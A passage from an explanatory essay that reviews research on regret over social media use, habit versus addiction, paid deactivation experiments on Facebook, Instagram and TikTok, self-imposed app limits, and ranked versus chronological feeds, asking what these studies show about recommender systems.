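The most recent of these studies, by Ahmed and colleagues, followed 21 Android users aged 18 to 33 for a week and collected 1,445 ratings, each soon after a session ended. Participants rated their regret and whether they had spent less or more time than intended, both on scales from 1 to 7. Regret correlated at 0.48 with the reported gap between intended and actual time, but at only 0.20 with logged session length. In a statistical model with both measures, the effect of the gap hardly changed, while the effect of length halved.

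This agrees with the two-self model, in which a long session does no harm if the user wanted it. But people reported both their regret and the gap between intended and actual time in the same short survey, so anyone annoyed with themselves could have marked both high. The phone recorded session length, so annoyance could not have inflated its link to regret in the same way. A fairer test would be to ask people as they open the app how many minutes they intend to stay, then subtract their answer from the logged time. The average answer on the time question was 4.19, so participants believed they had overshot only slightly.

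Data on short video are still limited. YouTube had the highest average regret (3.80), followed by TikTok (3.61), and X averaged 2.53. But TikTok, X and four other apps accounted for only 18.4% of the sessions, and the software couldn't separate YouTube's short clips from its other videos. One participant described opening an app to look up something important and getting caught up in the short videos that appeared first.

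The researchers also interviewed 16 of the participants, and several described what Ahmed and colleagues call time blindness. Some knew they were staying too long and carried on anyway, including one who had a deadline. Others noticed only afterwards, such as a woman who opened her phone to relax before sleep and found that two hours had passed. In a 2022 study, Baughan and colleagues describe this kind of absorbed scrolling as a form of everyday dissociation, similar to getting lost in a book. A reader who looks up from a novel at midnight may be delighted, so although absorption makes it easy to stay too long, it doesn't show that the time was badly spent. It also limits what people can report about the content, because someone who hardly remembers the posts can regret the two hours but can't tell the platform which posts to remove.

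Regret would be more useful to a platform that could predict it without asking users. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict, from phone records available before a session began, whether the person would regret it more than usual. They scored their models by the probability of ranking a regretted session above one that wasn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model trained on other sessions by the same people scored 0.73, but a model applied to new people scored only 0.54. Even the 0.73 may be too high, because the researchers split each person's sessions at random, so the model could learn from some sessions that a given day had gone badly and use this to predict others from the same day. The low score for new people suggests that results from surveying a few users may not apply to everyone else. A platform might do better, however, because it can also see the posts and how the user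 behaves during the session.

### Habit or addiction

People who regret their use often say they are addicted, but researchers disagree about whether that is the right word. Some consider social media use a behavioral addiction sustained by a stream of easy rewards, a view Ahmed and colleagues summarize. Others think heavy use is mostly habit, triggered automatically by notifications and app icons. Under either account, a person may repeatedly act against their own goals.

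Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued for the habit account in the journal *Scientific Reports* in November 2025. They surveyed 1,204 US adults in two studies. The first used an approximately representative sample of 380 Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). The researchers asked about symptoms of addiction, such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life, and also whether people would call their own use an addiction or a habit, as Nautilus' *You may not need to slow your scroll* reports. The main result, according to Net Influencer's *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media, study finds*, was that 18% described themselves as addicted, but only 2% met the criteria for addiction risk on a scale of six symptoms. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson adds that even fewer are probably addicted,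 since a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group.

If both percentages describe the first sample, they represent about 68 people and 8 people. The gap is too large to be chance, but its meaning is less clear. The symptom scale is also a self-report, so the study compares two things people say about themselves, and the size of the at-risk group depends on the cutoff the scale's designers chose. Many people also use "addicted" loosely, as they might about a television series. Someone without cravings or withdrawal would be wrong to claim a clinical addiction, but her use would still be compulsive if she opened Instagram twenty times a day after resolving not to.

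The habit account doesn't make engagement data any more trustworthy, either, as the woman at the bus stop shows.

The second study bears more directly on measuring regret because it examined how the addiction label affects people. In a passage from the paper quoted in Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*, the researchers conclude that the label reduces feelings of control, increases self-blame and makes the experience slightly less positive. Because self-blame is a large part of regret, people's regret scores could rise if the media teach them to call their scrolling an addiction, even if their feeds stay the same. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) reports a suggestion that the media's frequent use of the word may explain why so many people apply it to themselves.

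A platform that compares this year's regret scores with last year's could mistake the effect of a change in the news for the effect of a change in its product. It can largely avoid this by randomly assigning users to two versions of the feed in the same month, since the news will be the same for both groups.

### When regret misleads

Random assignment shows which of two feeds causes more regret, but not what people regret. Four kinds of distortion are worth checking for separately.

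Mood at the time of asking is probably the easiest source of error to detect. A man who has just quarreled with his brother may regret everything he did that day, including an hour of chess videos he would not otherwise regret. The evening ratings in the Guo study are open to this problem, because one bad evening could raise the regret scores for a whole day. A researcher can record people's mood and ask them to re-rate a few old sessions on randomly chosen days. If a person rates the same session worse whenever they feel low, mood accounts for part of the score.

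Hindsight is harder to deal with. A student watches football the night before an exam and regrets it only when he fails. Cho and colleagues give a similar example of a person who enjoys some YouTube videos but regrets them hours later because an assignment is late. The later judgment may be unfair to a choice that was reasonable at the time, or it may be the first to reflect all the consequences. Ahmed and colleagues found no relation between regret and how long people took to answer, but they had excluded answers that came more than an hour after the session, and they didn't ask about the same session twice. Asking immediately, the next morning and a week later would be a better check, especially if people also reported what had happened in between. Regret that grows only among students who did badly is hindsight about the exam, but if it also grows among those who did well, the first answers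 probably understated it.

Low regret right after use may be falsely reassuring, because an item's immediate appeal may still influence the user's feedback. *Recommendation and Temptation* models feedback on an item as a weighted average of its reflective value and its immediate appeal, with more weight on reflective value than the person gives it when choosing. Suppose a clip has a reflective value of 2 and an appeal of 8, while a documentary has 6 and 3. If the user gives reflective value 40% of the weight when choosing, the clip wins by 5.6 to 4.2. If she gives it 60% in her feedback, the documentary wins by 4.8 to 4.4. Her feedback ranks the two correctly, but the gap is only 0.4, compared with 4 in reflective value.

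Learned guilt may instead inflate reported regret. People have heard for years that screen time is bad for them, and may report regret because they think they ought to feel it. One participant in the Cho study said that Instagram has parts that "everyone knows are meaningless to use." Cho and colleagues warn that students at a top university may be especially sensitive about wasted time. General guilt about screens can't explain everything, since participants in both the Cho and Guo studies regretted messaging much less than scrolling on the same phone. And in the Ahmed study, only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people, so the scores don't simply reflect who is prone to guilt. But people could easily have learned to feel guilty about scrolling in particular. A researcher could test this by showing everyone the same posts, but telling half of them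 that an algorithm chose the posts and the other half that friends did. If the first group reports more regret, the difference comes from the label.

Regret about lost time is the distortion that matters most for a ranker. Participants in the Cho study often said that whether they regretted a session depended on what they should have been doing, such as studying, sleeping or talking to the people at their table. Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) asked people what they would rather have done than use their phones. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was 0.3 points higher at night, even after allowing for longer sessions, and attribute the difference to competition with sleep. However, they defined night as midnight to 10 a.m., which includes morning use. They also report more regret when a session followed the use of a work app, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

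Suppose a clip is worth 1.2 to a man whenever he watches it. At the bus stop in the morning, his alternative is worth 0.2, so he gains 1. At midnight, his alternative is sleep, worth 2, so he loses 0.8 and regrets watching. A ranker that learned from his midnight regret would demote the clip and make his mornings worse. Replacing it at midnight with a documentary worth 1.5 would still leave him 0.5 worse off than if he had gone to bed. The platform can check whether the clip or the hour is the problem by asking him about individual clips the next day, when he has time to spare, and by comparing his regret about similar clips at different hours. If he likes the clips and his regret depends on the hour, he needs help stopping at midnight more than he needs a different ranking.

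## Taking the service away in deactivation experiments

Someone who regrets an evening on Instagram is comparing it with an imagined evening without the app. In a deactivation experiment, researchers observe the alternative by paying a randomly chosen group of users to close their accounts for a time and comparing them with users who kept theirs open.

In these experiments, most users want a fair amount of money to stay away from a service for a few weeks, which suggests that they value it. But those who take the money and stay away report feeling slightly better on average. If use were good evidence of benefit, which is the assumption behind training a feed on engagement, they ought to feel worse.

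### From a named price to a closed account

Researchers begin many of these experiments by asking each user for her willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which she would close her account for, say, four weeks. They then draw an offer at random, which discourages her from exaggerating. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives the offered amount and closes the account. Otherwise, she keeps the account and gets nothing.

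Suppose four weeks of Instagram are worth $50 to her. If she says $80 and the draw is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $30 and the draw is $40, she has to accept a deal that costs her $10. She therefore does best by answering $50.

The researchers next randomly choose which of the willing users will deactivate their accounts. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, mood, self-discipline and everything else, so a later difference between them probably comes from the deactivation. The researchers also have to check that the accounts stay closed, ideally using the platform's records, because people may start using the service again without reporting it.

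At the end, both groups answer questions about their mood and how they spent their time, and some studies add records from participants' phones. The researchers may then ask again how much money participants would accept to give up the service. If people missed it less than they expected, or lost the habit of opening it, they should now accept less.

Random assignment can't correct for who joins the study. Someone who would leave the service only for $1,000 won't take part in a study that pays $100, so the study can't show how leaving would have affected her.

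### What 0.05 of a standard deviation means for a person

Researchers usually report changes in mood in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, and a gain of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the middle to the 52nd percentile.

The gain can also be expressed in survey answers. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time." Their figures imply that one standard deviation was about 0.83 of a step. A gain of 0.05 standard deviations is therefore about 0.04 of a step, equivalent to one person in 24 moving from "sometimes" to "often"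 while nobody else changed.

An average gain of 0.05 could mean that everyone gained 0.05, which no one would notice, or that one person in ten gained 0.5 and the rest gained nothing. The second would matter a great deal to the people affected, and it is what we would expect if compulsive use is a serious problem for a minority.

### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

In an influential early experiment, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* reports the experiment. The sample was 1,661 people, according to *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, a newspaper article by Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) about their research.

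Participants who deactivated their accounts spent less time online and more time on offline activities, including watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. They also reported being happier, less anxious and less depressed.

After the experiment ended, people who had deactivated their accounts used Facebook much less than the comparison group and put a lower value on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that traditional measures may overstate how much consumers benefit from the service. When people who use Facebook every day name a price for giving it up, they are partly guessing what life without it would be like, and those who had tried that life lowered their price.

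### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

The 2025 paper reports two much larger experiments from before the 2020 US presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, 10.6 million on Facebook and 2.6 million on Instagram. The researchers kept people who used the service for at least 15 minutes a day and would stop using it for $25 a week. This left 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, less than 1% of those invited.

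The researchers randomly assigned 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and paid them $150. The other 73% formed the control group, but they also deactivated for the first week and received $25. This design was unusual because everyone deactivated an account and knew the study was about deactivation. It reduced the risk that one group would drop out more often, or would give the answers it thought the researchers wanted.

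The experiment therefore measures the effect of five further weeks away, but not the effect of the first week. Participants answered the survey between November 4 and 18 about the previous four weeks, which excluded the control group's week away. But for those who answered late, up to half of that period came after all the accounts had reopened, which may have made the effect look slightly smaller.

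Participants could return at any time if they gave up the payment. On a typical day, 15–20% of those who were paid to stay away still used the service, compared with about 90% of the control group. The estimates below adjust for these lapses, so they describe the effect of staying away completely.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Combined mood score (SD) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
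| Happier (SD) | +0.064 | +0.044 |
| Less depressed (SD) | +0.039 | +0.026 |
| Less anxious (SD) | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| Time on the service (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | no clear change |

The Facebook result is statistically strong, but the Instagram result is weaker. The researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, so some were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the threshold they had set in advance.

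The last two rows show that Facebook users moved about three-quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and Instagram users moved all of it. They mostly replaced one feed with others, such as TikTok and YouTube, so the mood results compare Facebook or Instagram with whatever replaced it. Allcott and Gentzkow say that restricting a wider set of apps could have had larger effects.

Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most, by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for everyone else were less than half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. On Facebook, people aged 35 and over gained more than younger ones. The researchers had not planned these comparisons and call them exploratory. If the four groups of Instagram users, divided by age and sex, really responded alike, chance would still produce differences this large about 6% of the time. The result for young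 women fits an existing worry about Instagram, so it is worth testing in a new experiment, but it is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

Allcott and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between heavier and lighter users in how much they gained from deactivating, even though the heavier users gave up more time and some of them presumably used the service compulsively. Time spent is therefore a doubtful way to identify the people who would benefit from leaving.

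Meta drew the sample, closed the accounts and supplied usage records, and eight of the paper's 27 authors worked there. The academics were not paid and had final say over the plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta's involvement is a reason to read the design closely, but it also gave the study far better records of who stayed away than many earlier experiments had. The result was mildly unwelcome to Meta, so it is hard to argue that the company steered the findings in its favor, though it might have preferred a small effect to a large one.

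### Are effects this small worth anything?

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson does not think the viral deactivation study shows that people can improve their mental health. In *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (Nicastro, 2025), he sets a threshold of 0.21 standard deviations for telling real psychological effects from noise, and 0.41 for effects that people might notice in daily life. He adds that nobody has clinically validated the survey questions as measures of depression or anxiety, and that we can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before an election.

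A fixed threshold is a poor test for random noise, because noise shrinks as a sample grows. The final Facebook survey was completed by 17,802 people, and the 95% interval around 0.060 runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a large sample doesn't remove bias, and a small bias could produce an effect of this size. For example, the group that stayed away was about two percentage points more likely to finish the final survey. The researchers checked how much this difference could have biased the result, and the overall Facebook effect stayed above zero even under pessimistic assumptions. They had no comparable check for participants who felt better because they expected to.

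Ferguson is on firmer ground about what people would notice. Few individuals could detect a change of 0.06 in themselves. His threshold of 0.41 is demanding, though. In a review of 419 randomized trials that Allcott and colleagues use as a benchmark, the average psychological intervention, such as mindfulness training or cognitive behavioral therapy, improved well-being by 0.27. That would fail the test too. Leaving Facebook did about 22% as much as the average intervention, and leaving Instagram about 15%. (The paper prints these two percentages in the reverse order.)

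The same paper compares its results with seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The precision-weighted average gain in those studies was 0.11, but individual results vary widely. A Facebook experiment by Mosquera and colleagues with 151 people found a gain of 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero, while a study of social media generally by Lambert and colleagues with 140 people found 0.47. Small samples often produce extreme results, and journals may be less likely to publish unremarkable ones. The far larger 2020 experiments are probably the better guide, and they suggest the gain is real but smaller than the earlier average. None of these studies isolates TikTok or short video, so they can't show whether giving up a feed made almost entirely of recommended clips would have a larger effect.

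A platform can't reliably replace a deactivation experiment with a less expensive comparison of the moods of heavy and light users in its own records. When Allcott and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their data, and also tracked the same people over time, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Project Mercury

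Meta had also started its own deactivation study. The main public account is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The brief argues the districts' side, and they chose its quotations from internal documents they obtained for the case.

According to the brief, Meta designed the study in late 2019 under the name Project Mercury. It planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who carried on as normal. The survey firm Nielsen would help, and the data would come from surveys, Meta's logs and participants' phones. In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

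Meta then stopped the project. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) also reports that the company internally attributed the negative findings to the "existing media narrative" about it. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether media conditioning could really explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that if Meta didn't publish bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco firms that had hidden their research on cigarettes.

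Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, rejects that comparison. In remarks quoted by Legal Reader, a legal news site, he says Meta designed the study to overcome expectation effects, which are changes that occur because people expect them. He says the pilot tested whether the design could do this, and the study ended because it could not. He adds that the result shows nothing about the actual effect of using the platform.

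His objection is reasonable. As with learned guilt in reports of regret, people may feel better after leaving because they think they should, and they can't help knowing that they have left. But this problem affects every deactivation experiment, and it is a reason to improve the design. Researchers could ask people beforehand whether they think Facebook harms them. If expectations explained the whole effect, those who thought it harmless should gain nothing by leaving. The internal presentation of the pilot results dates from September 2020, the same month Meta deactivated accounts for the election experiments. The control group in those experiments also left for a week, partly to reduce this problem, and Facebook users still gained from leaving.

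The brief doesn't give the number of people in the pilot or the size of the effect, so Project Mercury adds little to what the published experiments show about mood, though its result points in the same direction.

### Why people want money to leave

Participants in the Facebook experiment accepted $25 a week to deactivate their accounts. The control group spent about 51 minutes a day in the Facebook app, or roughly six hours a week, so the payment comes to about $4.20 an hour. Leaving Facebook slightly improved participants' mood, so it is puzzling that they wanted even a modest payment to do it.

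The price is also harder to dismiss as compulsion than a late-night session is, because stating the least she would accept for a month away is a deliberate decision for the user. In the two-self model, the forward-looking self makes this decision, and would ask for nothing if the feed had become so moreish that visits were worthless to her. If she asks for $50, then the service is giving her something, she is misjudging it, or leaving has some other drawback.

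A woman who opens Facebook at the bus stop every morning may overestimate how much she would miss it, because habit makes it hard for her to picture the wait without it. If so, a long break should lower both her use and the price she would ask to give Facebook up, and both fell in the 2018 experiment. This is good evidence that habit, or a mistaken forecast, explains part of the price. For it to explain the whole price, the price would have to fall close to zero, and Allcott and colleagues claim only that the usual measures may overstate Facebook's benefit.

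People may also pay for things that a mood survey doesn't measure. On Facebook they learn about a cousin's wedding, a road closure or a secondhand bicycle, and they can value knowing these things without feeling happier in the average week. The 2018 results support this explanation, since people who left knew less about the news. They may even prefer being informed when it lowers their mood. A price can reflect that preference in a way that three questions about feeling happy, depressed and anxious can't. So a slightly better mood doesn't prove that leaving made someone better off by the standard of reflective value.

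Withdrawal is a less convincing explanation. If people feel wretched for the first few days, they might reasonably want payment for that, even if they expect to feel better later. Short breaks should then look worse than long ones, but the one-week experiments by Mosquera and Lambert found no average harm, and neither did Meta's one-week pilot. A weekly average could still hide two bad days at the start, and the election experiments can't reveal an early dip because both groups were away in the first week. Daily mood reports would settle the matter fairly cheaply.

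Even without withdrawal, staying away can be difficult. The school districts' brief describes interviews that Meta held in 2019 with 24 people whose use of Facebook it considered problematic. Most had at some point deleted the app or deactivated their accounts to cut down, and none had found a full solution. Because Meta chose people who had a problem, the interviews can't show how common this is. But most of them had tried to leave without being paid to, which fits compulsive use better than a considered preference for Facebook.

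### The cost of being the only one to leave

The remaining explanation is that what a user loses by leaving depends on who else leaves. A student who quits Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen. If her friends all left with her, she would miss much less. She might therefore want to be paid to leave Instagram even if she wishes it did not exist.

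Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on more than 1,000 US college students in 2023. They asked each student for three prices, each covering four weeks of deactivation. The first was the payment she would need to leave while everyone else carried on. The second was the payment she would need after the researchers had asked all the other participants at her university to leave in exchange for money. The third was the payment she would demand, or offer, to have all the participants' accounts deactivated together, including her own. The researchers told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of their university signed up.

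| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave after others were asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A student's loss from being the only one absent can be worked out from the first and third prices. Call her well-being zero if nobody uses TikTok. She would pay $24 to reach that state, so with everyone using TikTok, including her, she is at −$24. Leaving alone would make her another $55 worse off:

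well-being off TikTok while others use it = −24 − 55 = −$79

She stays because −$24 is better than −$79, even though both are worse than zero. The same sum for Instagram gives −$6 with everyone on it and −$53 for a student who leaves alone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes the best available choice and everyone ends up worse off. (Economists usually set the well-being of non-users at zero however many other people use the product, which rules such traps out from the start.)

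Two further results support this reading. In *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief on the same experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues report that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok and 56% of those who didn't use Instagram would also pay to have the platform deactivated on their campus, though they had no habit to protect. When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished to see deactivated, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, which 40% gave for TikTok and 76% for Instagram.

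Other results are less consistent. Only 33% of TikTok users said outright that they would prefer a world without it, although 60% would pay to remove it from campus for four weeks. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would pay to remove it (46%). Some people might welcome a month off without wanting the service gone forever, but that would explain only the TikTok figures.

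The second price is also odd. Students wanted $39 to give up TikTok even after their classmates had been asked to leave it. If students lose little by being off TikTok once most others are off it too, then they would value using it at $39 when few classmates did, compared with −$24 when everybody did. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may like having something that others are excluded from. Alternatively, the third price may partly reflect students' disapproval of TikTok, or of how much time other students spend on it.

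To check for this kind of disapproval, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Students wanted to keep those for themselves and everybody else, so a general dislike of technology companies or phones can't explain the results. The comparison is less useful for ruling out a specific dislike of social media, since few people have strong feelings about their classmates' use of maps.

The sample has limits too. About half of those who began the surveys chose not to join the deactivation study, and the participants were young and disproportionately women. Students also thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, which may have made some of them careless about the third price. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so carelessness probably didn't create the result. Bursztyn and colleagues published the final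 version in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025 with the same main conclusion.

For these students, the drawback of leaving alone seems to explain the puzzle better than habit or withdrawal does. The payment compensates them for missing what their friends are still doing. The election experiments may therefore also understate what people would gain by leaving together, since each participant left while most friends stayed. Allcott and Gentzkow mention this as one way the results could differ in other settings.

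The trap also differs from temptation because it can catch someone with perfect self-control. A student may check Instagram six times a day on purpose, so as not to be the last to hear about a party. A feed that counts her visits as enjoyment is wrong, but in a log they would be hard to tell apart from the visits of someone who enjoys the app. Better ranking might let her learn about the party in one visit instead of six, but she would still have the same reason to check.

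### The recommender is only one part of what disappears

People who deactivate Facebook lose the ranked feed along with their friends' photographs, local groups, event invitations, notifications and advertisements. The experiments measure the combined effect of losing all of these. The effect of losing the feed alone could be large, small or in the opposite direction.

Suppose the groups and invitations add 5 to a user's well-being and the ranker's choice of posts takes away 3. Closing her account lowers her well-being by 2, so the experiment makes the service look good even though the ranker harms her. For another user, friends' holiday photographs might take away 4 by making her feel inadequate, while the ranker adds 2 by mixing in things she enjoys. Leaving raises her well-being by 2, and someone might wrongly blame the ranker.

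Facebook's early history shows that this is a practical concern. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied its spread across US colleges in 2004 and 2005, comparing students at colleges that already had it with those at colleges still waiting. They estimate that access to Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a larger effect than the improvement in mood from leaving it in 2020. Facebook had no news feed at the time of the college rollout, so the harm did not come from a ranker that had misread students' clicks.

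The results are also harder to interpret because people switch to other apps. Those who left Instagram spent the time on their phones, partly on services with their own recommenders. If all these recommenders, including Instagram's, mistake compulsive use for preference, switching between them might not change anyone's mood, and the experiment would show no effect even though the mistake was present throughout.

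Deactivation experiments can therefore show that heavy use of a service is weak evidence that it benefits its users, but not whether its feed showed them the wrong posts. To test the feed, researchers have to leave the accounts open and change only the ranking, as in the experiment that assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed.

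## Limiting use and altering the feed

Researchers can also leave people's accounts open and test whether they use a service more than they want to, by paying them to use it less or letting them limit their own use. Changing the feed's ranking tests how much of that use the feed causes.

### Testing self-control with payments and limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song report an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited in spring 2020 through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed software on their Android phones that recorded every five seconds which app was on screen, but not what they viewed in it. The study focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

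The researchers define addiction as habit formation, where using an app now makes people want to use it more later, together with self-control problems, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit formation alone can be harmless. Someone who plays chess online this month may want to play more next month because she has improved.

To measure habit formation, they offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use of the six apps over three weeks, up to $150. That comes to about $2.50 for each hour given up. If use in one month had no influence on demand in the next, people would return to normal as soon as the payments stopped. They didn't:

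| Three-week period | Change in use, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Payment announced but not yet available | −5 |
| Payment available | −56 |
| First three weeks after it ended | −19 |
| Next three weeks | −12 |

About a third of the reduction lasted into the first period without payment and about a fifth into the second. Participants had predicted this persistence well in surveys. But they hardly cut down before the bonus period, even though starting early would have made the bonus easier to earn. Excluding the first days after the announcement, when the news itself may have briefly affected use, their early reduction was only about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for their habits. They seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but not to have acted on it.

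To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day. When time ran out, the phone blocked the app, though most people could get more time, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Participants earned nothing by setting limits. Someone who expects her future wishes to match her present ones has no use for such a tool, because it can only stop her from doing what she will want to do at the time. A person who sets a strict limit therefore shows that she expects to be tempted.

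The limits people set on their own use are useful evidence in the dispute between stated and revealed preference, because setting a limit is also a choice. An economist who distrusts surveys still has to explain why a person chooses in the morning to restrict the use she chooses at night.

The tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of those who had it still kept limits tighter than their earlier use. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, although 42% would not give up anything. Participants may have set limits partly to please the researchers, whose surveys walked them through the process and encouraged them to match their limits to their ideal use. But that motive should fade, and the tool still reduced use by 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers expect that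 the tool would have reduced use less without this guidance. Only about 5% of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to limit their phone use.

Limits also moved some use elsewhere. About 12 of the 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone, and participants reported slightly more use of the six services on other devices. The payment caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers don't know why the two differed. Perhaps people who hit a limit open another app because they are already holding the phone, while people earning a bonus find other things to do.

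### Whether people were better off

Both treatments brought people's phone use closer to what they considered ideal, by 0.41 standard deviations (SD) for the payment and 0.23 for the limits. They also lowered scores on two scales of addiction symptoms, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than intended. Effects on general well-being were smaller. The payment improved it by 0.09 SD, which was only marginally significant after correcting for testing several outcomes, and the effect of the limits (0.04 SD) was too small to distinguish from chance. Any gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness or anxiety.

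The combined survey benefits were two to three times as large for people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down, or who had scored high on addiction, as for everyone else. In the Facebook and Instagram deactivation experiments, by contrast, heavy use did not predict who gained most from leaving. A platform deciding whom to help would therefore do better to ask users whether they want to cut down than to look for the longest sessions in its logs.

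### How 22 minutes a day becomes 31%

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The researchers calculated this figure from a model rather than observing it directly, and the calculation is short enough to follow by hand.

The model treats temptation as if it were a discount on each hour of use. A payment of $2.50 an hour moved use by 56 minutes a day, and in the first three weeks the limits moved it by 24.3 minutes. If demand responds to price in a straight line, and if the limits removed all temptation, then temptation was worth

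$2.50 × (24.3 ÷ 56) ≈ $1.09 an hour

(using unrounded figures). A tax of that size would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

The second step adds habit. From the way the effect of the payment faded, the researchers estimate that an extra minute of use a day directly adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three-week period, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Removing temptation for good would therefore lower use by more than 24.3 minutes, because less use now means less demand later. If D is the long-run reduction, then

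D = 24.3 + 0.49 × D

D = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

and 48 is 31% of 153.

Half of the estimate thus comes from habit, the part the experiment supports least. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song note this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. Without the habit step, temptation accounts for 24.3 of the 153 minutes, or 16%.

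Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. People often gave themselves extra time, so the limits can't have removed all temptation. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps if strictly applied. Most of the researchers' alternative calculations give more than 31%, as does reweighting the sample to resemble the US population. The calculations also leave out the possibility that one person's use draws in friends, which would increase the effect of temptation across the population. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when most participants were using their phones more than usual, but their answers didn't clearly show worse self-control than the year before.

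The effect also varies widely around the average. When the researchers let temptation vary with the limits that participants set, its long-run effect was under 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The 16% figure seems to be roughly what the experiment measured, and 31% seems a reasonable projection. A June 2026 policy brief by the same researchers, also called *Digital Addiction*, rounds the 31% to about one-third of social media use, but it relies on the same 2020 experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

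The loss from overuse looks much smaller in money than in time. In the simplest version of the model, overuse costs the average participant about 22 cents a day, because she almost wanted the extra minutes anyway. That adds up to $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants gave up to keep the limits. Across 240 million American users, it would be about $19 billion a year. But the researchers caution that they can't do a full accounting, because they don't know whether months of lower use would bring peace of mind or regret about lost contact with friends.

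None of this shows how much of the excess use the ranking causes. The six apps include web browsers, which open whatever page the user asks for, and the experiment did not change any feeds.

### Replacing the ranking

The simplest way to test the ranking is to switch it off. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) estimate that drastic changes of this kind, including full deactivation, change use and engagement by roughly 20% to 50%.

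In the experiment on X described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues worked without the company's help and paid 4,965 users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed.

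The effect on use depended on which feed people started with. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD, while switching the other way lowered it by only 0.06 SD, which could be chance. Users reported their own engagement, so these figures can't be converted into minutes.

Part of the explanation may be that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. Users who moved to it began to follow more conservative activists, and followed accounts still appear in a chronological feed after the ranking is gone. Users who originally chose the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Changing a feed's ranker may leave part of its influence in place, because the accounts users follow still reflect what it once showed them.

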